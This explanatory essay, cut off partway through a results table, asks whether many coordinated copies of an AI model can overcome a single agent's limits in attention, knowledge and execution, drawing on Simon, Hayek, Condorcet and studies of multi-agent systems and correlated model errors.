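# Can many coordinated copies of an AI escape the limits of a single agent?

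## What limits a single AI agent, and why might copies help?

In multi-agent AI, many AI agents work on one task at the same time. Often they all run on the same model, so the group consists of copies of one system. In 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that around 10,000 agents working in parallel for 88 hours had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, describes this run and argues that extra agents help more with speed than with intelligence. Others think that enough coordinated copies could escape the limits of a single agent.

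### Instances, copies and coordinators

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to any text. An *instance* is one running process of the model, with its own working memory and task. *Copies* are instances that run on the same weights. An *agent* is an instance that uses tools, such as a search engine or a code editor, and takes many steps towards a goal. A *swarm* is a large group of agents working on a shared task.

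An instance's working memory is its *context window*, the amount of text it can hold at once. The window is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this "working memory" in its developer documentation and distinguishes it from the text the model was trained on. The largest Claude windows hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's tutorial *Parametric memory and context*.

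Every copy of a model has the same weights, which normally stay fixed while the copy works. Each copy also has its own context window, which fills up with instructions, documents and the copy's own output. If one copy reads a merger contract while another reads a laboratory notebook, both can explain what a warranty clause is, because that came with training. But the second copy has no access to the contract's terms unless somebody passes it the text.

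Text passes between instances mostly through a *coordinator*, an instance that divides a task, assigns the parts to others and combines their reports. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working example. When a user submits a question, the coordinator (Anthropic's term is "lead agent") makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the system truncates anything beyond 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan. It then starts several subagents and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and limits on what its part of the task covers. Each subagent searches in its own window and sends back a condensed result. The coordinator reads the results, decides whether to start more subagents, and then passes the findings to another agent that adds citations. In the version Anthropic evaluated, the coordinator ran on Claude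 Opus 4 and the subagents on Claude Sonnet 4, so the subagents were copies of one another but not of their coordinator.

### Three limits

*Attention* is what an instance can consider at once. A large company's records far exceed a window of a million tokens. Anthropic also warns that even when the text fits, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect it calls context rot. In the research system, for example, a coordinator deep in its search results could lose track of what it had set out to do if it had no saved plan.

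*Knowledge* is what the model learned in training plus what the instance has observed since. Anthropic describes an agent that searches the web for information that exists only in a company's Slack messages as "doomed from the start". Neither better reasoning nor more copies with the same web access would help it find that information.

*Execution* is what an instance can do in a given time. When Anthropic asked for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, a single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed to find the answer. A coordinator found it by splitting the list among subagents. Each subagent also had a fresh context window for its share of the companies, so we can't tell from the result alone how much of the gain came from speed and how much from the extra room for attention.

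Economists study limits of this kind as *bounded rationality*, an idea from Herbert Simon. Simon (2008), in *Rationality, bounded*, defines it as rational choice that takes account of the decision-maker's limits "of both knowledge and computational capacity". Knowledge is one of the limits already described, and computational capacity combines attention and execution, since it covers how much a mind can work through and how quickly.

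The idea replaced a very demanding picture of choice. Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, described the classical decision-maker as someone who knows all the alternatives, can compute the consequences of each, is certain how to value those consequences, and can compare them all on one consistent scale. Actual people fall short on every count, but Simon listed procedures that make their problems tractable. They can settle for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. They can replace a remote goal with tangible subgoals whose achievement they can measure. Or they can divide a decision among many specialists and coordinate the work through a structure of communication and authority.

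Simon held that the elaborate organisations of modern production and government can be understood only as ways of coping with the limits on what people can comprehend and compute. *What Simon Says* (Heukelom, 2007) takes the central theme of his research to be that people distribute decisions among themselves to reach a higher degree of rationality than an individual can. The general case for copies is the same argument applied to instances of an AI instead of people.

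But Simon also saw that such structures use up attention. In a 1971 essay, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he observed that information consumes its recipients' attention, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the effort a message takes therefore falls on the reader. He concluded that a new unit in an organisation, whether a department or a computer, reduces the load on everyone else only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". A subagent that reads dozens of web pages and returns a short list meets this condition. Some of Anthropic's early agents did not, because they distracted each other with excessive updates.

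### The argument for copies

Written out as premises, the optimistic argument is short.

1. Whoever holds a trained model can duplicate it cheaply.
2. The duplicates keep the model's skills and goals.
3. A coordinator can divide work among the duplicates.
4. The coordinator can recombine their results.
5. So the group lacks the limits of the individual.

Much of this was already in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He distinguished three forms of superhuman intellect: one that does what a human mind does but faster, one that is better in quality, and one that is collective. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This is a demanding standard, because current systems include companies and scientific communities. Katja Grace's guide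 to the chapter for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 5*, lists the advantages Bostrom saw in digital minds. People could duplicate them without limit, the duplicates could have well-aligned goals as a result, and some kinds could share memories.

In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace cautioned that the collective route needs a task that can be split into parallel parts, generally requires more communication, and cannot make any single unit as fast as a comparable system built for speed. For example, someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one.

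*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, makes the boldest version of the argument. It starts from a limit that Simon would have recognised. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, sees his company through filtered reports and dashboards and cannot directly oversee 200,000 employees. Patel imagines an AI equivalent that could, with copies of "AI Sundar" filling all 30,000 middle-management posts, reviewing every code change and answering every customer. A central "mega-Sundar" would keep starting specialised copies and reabsorbing what they learn through written summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or edits to the weights. Excellent engineers would no longer be scarce, because after the first one "the marginal copy costs pennies". The firm would also no longer have a principal–agent problem, in which employees pursue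 aims other than their employer's.

Dwarkesh was 25% confident that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He also expected some limits to remain. A firm that grows too large can lose touch with market realities in its internal planning, so it still needs profits and losses to correct it from outside. Its shareholders would also know far less than the AIs that run it. The essay's argument depends most on merging what a million copies have learned back into one model. If nobody can do that, mega-Sundar would again have to rely on reports.

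Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offers a more modest version. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagined a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields. He noted that the resources used to train it could then run millions of copies, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as humans do. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described the country as 50 million people and imagined them dividing their efforts among fields as different as software design and statecraft.

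Human-style collaboration presumably brings some of the problems humans have with it, and Amodei acknowledged that the country would still face limits. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, and laws, habits and physics also limit what can be done. He compares the situation to an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots does little good.

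In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) draw on the history of intelligence to argue for large groups of agents. They expect advanced intelligence to be plural and social, rather than a single mind that improves itself without end, because on their account the earlier leaps were social too. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the social group, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy carried this further. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the system he served was in effect more intelligent than he was. Evans and colleagues write that agents can now do something comparable on demand by starting copies, giving them different subtasks and recombining the results, and that any copy can repeat the process when it meets a subproblem it cannot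 solve alone.

Dwarkesh and Evans and colleagues both want many minds, but for nearly opposite reasons. Dwarkesh values the single coherent vision shared by every copy, while Evans and colleagues value disagreement between distinct perspectives and want institutions modeled on courts and markets to make use of it. Exact copies provide plenty of shared vision but little disagreement, unless different tasks, instructions or further training make them diverge. Evans and colleagues' own evidence also complicates their case for many minds. They report that reasoning models produce something like a debate between several perspectives within one chain of thought, and that this accounts for part of the models' accuracy on hard problems. If so, a single instance already has some of the benefit of a group.

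The safest premise is premise 1, that an AI can be duplicated cheaply, because copying a file costs almost nothing. But running each copy takes computation, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what each additional copy contributes, including whether more copies make a system more capable or only faster.

Premise 2, that duplicates keep the original's skills and goals, is true of the weights at the moment of copying. It is less obviously true of agents that have since worked separately on different material, and the specialised versions that both Dwarkesh and Amodei want would no longer be exact copies. One open question is therefore whether copies keep the same values when they work apart. Another is whether copies of one model can know more than a single copy, since they share the same gaps as well as the same skills.

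Dividing the work (premise 3) is easy when the task is to look up the boards of a list of companies, and hard when every part of a problem affects every other. In the hard case, premise 3 depends on whether many instances can attend to more material than one can when it all has to be understood together. Recombining the results (premise 4) depends on how much effort it takes to keep the instances informed, and on why instances with the same goal still fail to coordinate. Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the limits came from the individual agent. If the obstacle is a cell culture that takes a week to grow, the question becomes how far adding instances extends what an AI can do in the world.

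An opposing thesis accepts that groups are powerful but holds that dividing work among copies turns limits on thinking into limits on organisation. When information doesn't fit in one instance's context window, many instances can share it, but they then have to report to each other, reconcile their results and check them.

Simon saw the human version of this problem in Milwaukee in 1934–35, where the school board and the public works department jointly managed the city's playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the programme's aims and did not seem to be competing for territory, yet they argued continually over how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. One saw a playground as a green oasis in a crowded city, while the other saw it as a place where children could play together with adult guidance. Two decades later, Simon and a colleague analysed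 how business executives had read the same written case, and found that the sales and accounting people saw a sales problem while the manufacturing people saw a problem of internal organisation. Copies of one model don't start with separate careers as those executives did, but a coordinator that gives one copy the maintenance budget and another the play supervision starts to create the same kind of difference between them.

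## Can many instances pay attention to more than one can?

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI coding tools, noted in March that models had improved dramatically in two years but their context windows had barely grown, with a maximum of around a million tokens. He added that benchmark results are often better below 200,000 tokens. If that holds in general, an instance can make good use of only about a fifth of its window.

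In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Stanford researchers Tran and Kiela list several reasons why models do worse with longer texts. A model spreads its attention more thinly over a longer text, irrelevant material distracts it, and it may miss a fact because of where the fact sits, for example in the middle. They also cite Yufeng Du and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that length alone makes models perform worse, even when the models retrieve the relevant passage perfectly. A 2025 newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, adds that long texts full of nearly overlapping code can confuse models (*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*).

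These effects give a coordinator a reason to split material among several instances even when it would all fit in one context window. When the material is too large for any single window, splitting it is the only way to have all of it read at once.

### How a coordinator splits the material

To divide a large pile of text, the coordinator needs only an outline of it, such as a list of files. Each instance reads its part in a fresh window and sends back a short report, so most of the text never enters the coordinator's own window. The content of the reports depends heavily on the instructions. When the coordinator in Anthropic's research system told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one of them looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

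The coordinator in that system also waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish before continuing. Meanwhile, it couldn't redirect them and they couldn't coordinate with each other, so a clue that one subagent found had no effect on another's search until the next round.

### An example with 10,000 documents

Suppose a company wants to search 10,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in total. That is fifty times the largest window. A coordinator starts fifty instances and gives each one 200 documents, enough to fill a million-token window. In practice it would use a few more instances, because each needs some room for its instructions and reasoning. Each instance returns a 2,000-token report, so the coordinator has 100,000 tokens to read, which it can do comfortably. The reports are 500 times shorter than the documents, which leaves an average of ten tokens per document,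 about the length of a title.

This is enough for many purposes. If the company wants every contract that contains a certain clause, each reader can judge its documents separately and list the few that qualify, and the coordinator only has to join the lists. The group covers fifty times as much text as one window holds and loses almost nothing that matters to the question.

But suppose the discovery depends on two particular documents, a maintenance log that records an odd fault in a pump and a supplier's letter that mentions a new type of seal. If the coordinator deals out the documents at random, the reader with the log also gets 199 of the other 9,999 documents, so the chance that it has the letter too is about 2%. If the discovery needs three documents, the chance that one reader gets all three is about 1 in 2,500.

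Both halves can still reach the coordinator's context window if each reader's report mentions its half. That is unlikely when a report has only ten tokens per document, because neither the log nor the letter looks important by itself. If each reader independently has a one-in-ten chance of mentioning its half, both halves reach the coordinator only 1% of the time. Copies of one model may also overlook the same kinds of detail.

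A coordinator can improve these odds, but each method has a drawback. It can sort the documents by subject first, which groups related documents but makes links between subjects harder to find. If it already suspects the seals, it can run a second round and ask every reader about them, but this doesn't help find a link that nobody suspects. Or it can make sure that, for every pair of documents, at least one instance reads both. To do that, it could divide the pile into 100 blocks of 100 documents and give each possible pair of blocks to a different instance. This takes 4,950 instances and 99 times as much reading, and the reports total 9.9 million tokens, nearly ten times what the coordinator's window can hold.

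The loss of quality in long texts makes the choice harder. To keep each instance at 200,000 tokens, the coordinator would need 250 of them, with 40 documents each. They would presumably read more carefully, but the chance that one of them holds both the log and the letter would fall to 0.4%, and their reports would take up 500,000 tokens.

### A mouse brain divided among 1,946 agents

In October 2026, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research tried this kind of division on real data. They aimed to find promising biological connections in data from millions of brain cells, according to OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. The data came from an atlas of the mouse brain. Wigdor, Rohani and colleagues (2026) made the atlas by disrupting 1,947 disease-associated genes and recording how gene activity changed across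 more than 7.7 million cells, as reported in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq*.

According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), the study's preprint gives the number of agents as 1,946, almost exactly one per gene, rather than the thousands in the headline. All used GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences. Each agent took one genetic change, studied how the cells had responded and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026) reports that the researchers then combined the agents' reports into a "reasoning atlas" that connects genes, cell changes, references and possible mechanisms. The analysis took 32 minutes.

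The researchers also compared the distributed agents with a single agent. On the largest workload, the distributed agents cited more than 700 papers and the single agent cited 11. Biologists read 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written each one. They preferred the distributed agents' report in 75% of judgements and the single agent's in 16.7%, and called the rest ties.

The citation counts are good evidence of breadth. A single agent that has to cover many genes in one window has little room for papers about any one of them, while an agent with one gene can use its whole window for that gene. We can't tell from the counts whether either system understood the papers it cited.

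The experts' preference was based on ratings of the reports' novelty, support from evidence, priority for further study and confidence. IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* warns that such ratings don't measure whether the conclusions are correct. Only experiments can settle that, and the laboratory tests haven't been done yet. The article also notes that the human benchmark for speed, several months to a year for the same work, is PerturbAI's estimate. No human team did the analysis alongside the agents.

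It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from dividing the material and how much from extra computation. Nearly 2,000 agents would normally use far more computation than one, and neither IT之家 nor Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* mentions any attempt to equalise it. A single agent that worked through the genes one after another, with a fresh context window for each, would have been a stronger baseline.

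Two of the leads show which links this division makes easy. The first concerns DCTN1, a gene associated with Perry syndrome, a rare condition that can cause Parkinson's-like symptoms. When the researchers disrupted DCTN1, the genes that produce cholesterol became more active. The agents connected this with earlier research in which cells made more cholesterol when they had trouble moving it around internally. One agent had everything needed to make this connection, because its assignment included the DCTN1 data and it could search the literature.

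The second lead is a contrast between two genes, Tsc1 and Tsc2, which work together to regulate cell growth and metabolism. In some neurons of the cerebellum, losing Tsc2 changed the activity of many genes involved in communication between neurons more than losing Tsc1 did. Each agent had one genetic change, so somebody presumably had to compare two agents' results to see this. Links between parts can therefore still be found after the work is divided. But biologists already knew that these two genes act together, which made them an obvious pair to compare. The atlas has 1,947 genes, which form about 1.9 million possible pairs, and there is no such hint for most of them.

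According to Tom's Guide, the neuroscientist Tomasz Nowakowski said in OpenAI's announcement that some scientific clues are already available but scattered across different fields. Assigning each agent a gene suits such clues, because the agent can search every field for its gene, but it is less suited to clues scattered across genes.

### What Anthropic's gain cost

Anthropic had reported in 2025 that its research system, which uses the same procedure, outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. The single agent ran on Claude Opus 4, the same model as the system's coordinator, so a better model doesn't explain the gain. However, Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, which could have risen, for example, from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. It also says that the system does best on questions that branch into many independent directions.

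The group used much more text to achieve this result. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which Epoch AI calculates is 3.75 times as many as the single agent. Anthropic thinks multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. In its analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%.

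Epoch AI argues that a single agent with 3.75 times its usual token budget would not have done as well, because models in 2025 lacked the long-context abilities to make use of so many tokens in one window. If that is right, dividing the work helps because it lets a system use more tokens than a single agent could in one window. Otherwise, the division itself may add little.

The gain is also limited to certain tasks. Anthropic says that its approach works poorly when all the agents need the same context or when their subtasks depend on each other, and it considers most coding harder to divide than research. Epoch AI says it is an open problem what share of tasks divide well, but it believes that most economically relevant tasks can be divided, partly because agents could share some context as they work.

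### One agent with the same budget

Anthropic's figures don show how one agent compares with a group given the same total computation. Tran and Kiela tested this in an *equal-budget comparison*. They measured computation in thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while it reasons, and didn't count the prompt or the final answer.

They begin with a theoretical argument. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's window, and M the messages that the final agent in a group receives. Because the group produces M from C, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

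I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C carries about the answer. Summarising can lose some of this information but can't add any. An agent that holds C could write the group's messages itself and then do whatever the group's final agent would do with them, so its lowest possible error rate is never higher than the group's.

The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context window perfectly. A real agent works with a degraded version of C, and the theorem doesn't establish whether that version is better or worse than M. The theorem also doesn't settle the case of the 10,000 documents, because no instance can hold them all, so the single agent it assumes doesn't exist.

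Tran and Kiela tested four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families on two sets of multi-hop questions, which require several facts in a chain, such as the birthplace of the director of a film that won a certain prize. They compared a single agent with five kinds of group. In the sequential group, a planner breaks the question into steps, a series of workers takes one step each and passes its results on, and a final agent writes the answer. In the debate group, two agents answer independently and criticise each other before a third decides. Average accuracy over all models and both question sets was as follows.

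| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential group | Debate group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The groups did better at 100 tokens, but that is too few for either side to reason usefully. Tran and Kiela report that at every larger budget, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. It also used fewer tokens than the groups, which was possible because the budget was only a maximum. With larger budgets, the debate group almost caught up. When the researchers removed the limit and tried several versions of Gemini, the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead of the sequential group.

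With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sequential group correctly answered 72 questions that the single agent got wrong, while the single agent correctly answered 124 that the group got wrong. The group's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities. But on 23 of the questions that only the single agent got right, the group had written down the correct answer while reasoning and then left it out of its final response. The group therefore covered more but lost information between its steps, even on questions that one agent could take in whole.

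To find out when a group might beat a single agent, Tran and Kiela damaged the text, using one Qwen3 model and a budget of 1,000 tokens. They replaced some words with a blank symbol or random words. The single agent was still ahead with 30% of the text replaced, but the sequential group won at 70%, most clearly when the replacements were random words. When they deleted words instead, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest setting. It also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic.

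They conclude that groups help most when relevant text is hard to tell from misleading text, and that length alone is a weaker reason to use a group. Their theory also predicts that a group could outperform a single agent when a text is so long that the single agent uses it badly, but they didn't test texts of that length.

The study is therefore most informative about problems that fit in one window, where dividing the work adds overhead and brings little benefit, and less so about the 10,000 documents, where reading takes up most of the tokens. A fair comparison for fifty instances would be one instance that reads the same fifty batches in turn, writes 2,000 tokens of notes on each and clears its window in between. It would also finish with 100,000 tokens of notes. It could keep its earlier notes in view as it read, and so recognise the relevance of the supplier's letter if it had noted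 the pump fault. This suggests that the extra attention comes from the fresh windows, which a single instance could also have.

### The coordinator's window

Dividing text among instances removes the limit on how much the system can read, but it can still consider only a limited amount together, and in this design that limit falls on the coordinator. If the usable window holds W tokens and each report takes r tokens, the coordinator can read at most W/r reports. Each report covers up to W tokens of source material, so one coordinator can oversee up to W²/r tokens.

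With a window of a million tokens and reports of 2,000, the system can cover 500 million tokens, or 100,000 documents like those in the example. If quality holds up only to 200,000 tokens, it can cover 20 million, which is less than half of the company's documents. The total depends on both the readers' windows and the coordinator's, so a fivefold loss of usable window shrinks it by a factor of 25. Shorter reports or a layer of intermediate coordinators would raise the total again, but each layer of summaries loses more detail.

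The coordinator can recover some of that detail by reading the original documents. With 100,000 tokens of reports in a million-token window, it has room to read about 180 of the 10,000 documents together in full. To stay below 200,000 tokens, it can read only 20. Either way, it has to choose them using reports that average ten tokens per document, and neither the pump log nor the supplier's letter is likely to stand out.

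## Can copies of one model know more than a single copy?

In the example of the 10,000 documents, one instance had read the pump log and another had read the supplier's letter, so the group knew more than any of its members. But all fifty instances had the same training. If the model had never learned how a seal can damage a pump, none of them would have understood the connection, even after reading both documents. How much copies add therefore depends on whether the knowledge comes from what they read or from their training.

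### Training, observation and local experience

Copies of one model share the knowledge stored in their weights. If training left the model with the wrong date for a treaty, a thousand copies will all have the wrong date. Extra copies can bring out more of what the weights contain, because a model may recall an obscure fact in only one attempt out of fifty, but they can't recall a fact the model never learned.

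Other knowledge comes from what an instance reads, looks up or measures. Copies with different material observe different things, which is why OpenAI's agents, each assigned one gene, cited many more papers than a single agent did. But a thousand copies that all read the same ten web pages have no more source material than one copy that reads them.

Some knowledge also comes only from acting in a particular place, such as knowing which supplier delivers on time. The economist Hayek (1945) based his case against central planning on this kind of knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He granted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but argued that an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, surplus stock or a half-empty cargo ship. Almost everyone has some knowledge of this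 kind that nobody else has.

Hayek thought that planners could never collect all this. They would have to work from statistics, which lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to a particular decision. He therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who needs surprisingly little information from elsewhere. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, which is enough reason for its users to use less. They don't have to know whether a mine has closed or a new use for tin has appeared.

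A thousand copies could gather a lot of local knowledge at once if each ran a different warehouse, but none if they were all in a data centre with the same files. Part of Hayek's argument is weaker for AI than for human planners, because an AI coordinator can read detailed written reports instead of statistics, as the mega-Sundar in Dwarkesh Patel's essay would. But a copy still has to recognise that a detail matters before reporting it, and surplus stock may be sold before the coordinator reads about it.

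### Why agreement among copies is weak evidence

Copies might also be more reliable as a group because they can check one another. If 900 out of 1,000 copies give the same answer, that seems like a reason to trust it. The classic argument for trusting majorities is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it applies to a group choosing between two options by majority vote, and it assumes that the voters are competent and independent. Voters are competent if they are right more often than wrong, and independent if, given the correct answer, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

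Under these conditions, a group's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time.

Even human voters rarely meet the second condition, independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem from premises they consider defensible, in which large groups do better than small ones but can still be wrong. Copies of one model have more in common than most human voters do, because they have the same training and often the same instructions.

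Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what unanimity is worth when advisers really are independent. If each of K advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, a unanimous panel is right with probability

1 / (1 + (q/p)^K)

If five independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, they are 98.6% likely to be right when they all agree. If the five are instead copies that always give the same answer, they are still right only 70% of the time. A user who sees five matching answers can't tell which case applies.

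Sasahara and colleagues also show that independent advisers should often disagree. If twenty such advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but there is a 61% chance that at least two will dissent. If copies of a model rarely disagree, the questions may be easy, but on hard questions the lack of dissent suggests that the copies make the same errors.

### What a thousand copies are worth

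For averaged estimates, there is a formula for how much shared errors matter. Suppose n copies estimate how long a bridge repair will take, and somebody averages their answers. Each error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the *error correlation*, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The term in brackets appears because each copy's error overlaps with those of the n − 1 others. An average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent judgments:

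n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where it accounts for the tendency of people in one household to answer alike. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies it to repeated attempts by a language model. As n grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, ten copies are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand to about 3.3. A million more would add almost nothing, because 30% of the error variance is common to every copy and averaging can only remove the rest.

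This result describes performance over many questions. On a single question, Bay and Yearick found that repeated attempts by one small model were almost independent, given how often the model gets that question right. The correlation appears across questions, because the model gets some right more often than others. So running a thousand copies can show very precisely how the model tends to answer the question about the bridge, but not how far that tendency is from the truth.

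### How strongly do models' errors correlate?

Two Google researchers, Zhang and Martinez (2025), measured something close to the case of copies in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They had seven open-weight models judge whether a proposed answer to a reasoning question agreed with the reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times, with enough randomness in its sampling that its judgment could vary. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between a model's judgments of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

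These were fairly small models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and all ten judgments used the same material. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on a mathematics competition for AI systems, rejects the intuitive remedy of giving each copy a different approach, such as telling one to try small cases first and another to work backwards. It argues that the model's own ability matters much more.

Using different models also helps less than their number suggests. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. On two other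 sets of questions, the nine were equivalent to 2.4 and 2.5 independent judges. The values for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8.

On the main set, the nine-model panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best member was ahead by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because nobody can be sure beforehand which judge will be best. Kohli also counts any departure from the majority of 100 human annotators as an error, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. Still, *RoPoLL* (2026) found a similar pattern, with average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 among 13 model judges, depending on the test. A panel with such correlations, however large, is equivalent to at most 1.4 to 2.0 independent judges.

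Models' errors may become more correlated as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different developers and architectures.

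The developer's name is therefore a poor guide to whether models err independently. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were a Gemma and a Qwen model, from separate families. The study also replaced a single judge with groups of models. Accuracy rose by 10 points with the group whose errors least resembled the judge's, and by 3 points with the group whose errors most resembled them. The study tested only six groups, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits the theory.

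### Finding a right answer and recognising it

In the cases so far, the copies have had to settle on an answer by averaging or voting. Sometimes, though, a group needs only one member to be right. If a thousand copies try to prove a theorem and one succeeds, the 999 failures don't matter, provided that someone can tell which proof is correct.

Bay and Yearick call the share of problems with at least one correct attempt *coverage*, and the choice of a final answer *selection*. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 1% of its attempts and a particular wrong answer in 30%. The chance of at least one right answer in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 63% for 100 attempts and above 99.99% for 1,000. But in a vote among 1,000 attempts, the wrong answer gets about 300 votes and the right one about ten, so adding copies also makes the right answer nearly certain to lose. If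 the model never produces the right answer, no number of attempts will help.

Interest in this gap grew after Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem from several models in 2024. Bay and Yearick reanalysed their logs of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama-3-8B, a small model, had solved nearly every problem at least once, but its most common answer was right on only 87% of them. The gap was larger for an even smaller model on harder problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Choosing the most common answer raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 attempts, after which it levelled off, but 88% of the problems had at least one correct answer among 256 attempts.

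High coverage can also overstate what a group of models knows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the right option on 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions, and the paper concludes that the collective "knows" the answer. But if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guesses would be right 98.7% of the time. The models' majority vote was right on only 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Voting didn't help because models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

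Repeated attempts are therefore most valuable when a reliable checker can replace the vote. Formal proofs are the clearest case, because a proof assistant, a program that verifies every logical step, accepts a valid proof even if a thousand other attempts failed. Programmers can likewise run code against a set of tests. In both cases, checking an answer is much easier than finding one, so a group benefits from the rising coverage even when correct answers are rare.

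Tests are a weaker checker than a proof assistant because wrong code can pass them. Suppose one program in 1,000 is correct and the tests wrongly accept 1% of the others. Among 1,000 attempts, about eleven pass, and only one of them is correct. Adding copies doesn't improve that ratio, but better tests do. Many tasks, such as judging a business plan or ranking the leads from the mouse-brain data, have no quick and dependable checker.

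### Do teams listen to the member who knows?

If one member of a group has the right answer, it could try to persuade the others. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using teams with no coordinator or assigned roles. In the standard set-up, four agents gave their individual opinions, held four rounds of discussion and then voted.

In one group of experiments, teams of different models answered 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The researchers told some teams which member had the most expertise on each question and gave the others no information about expertise. They then compared the teams' accuracy with the best single model's and with the share of questions that at least one member could answer.

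| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
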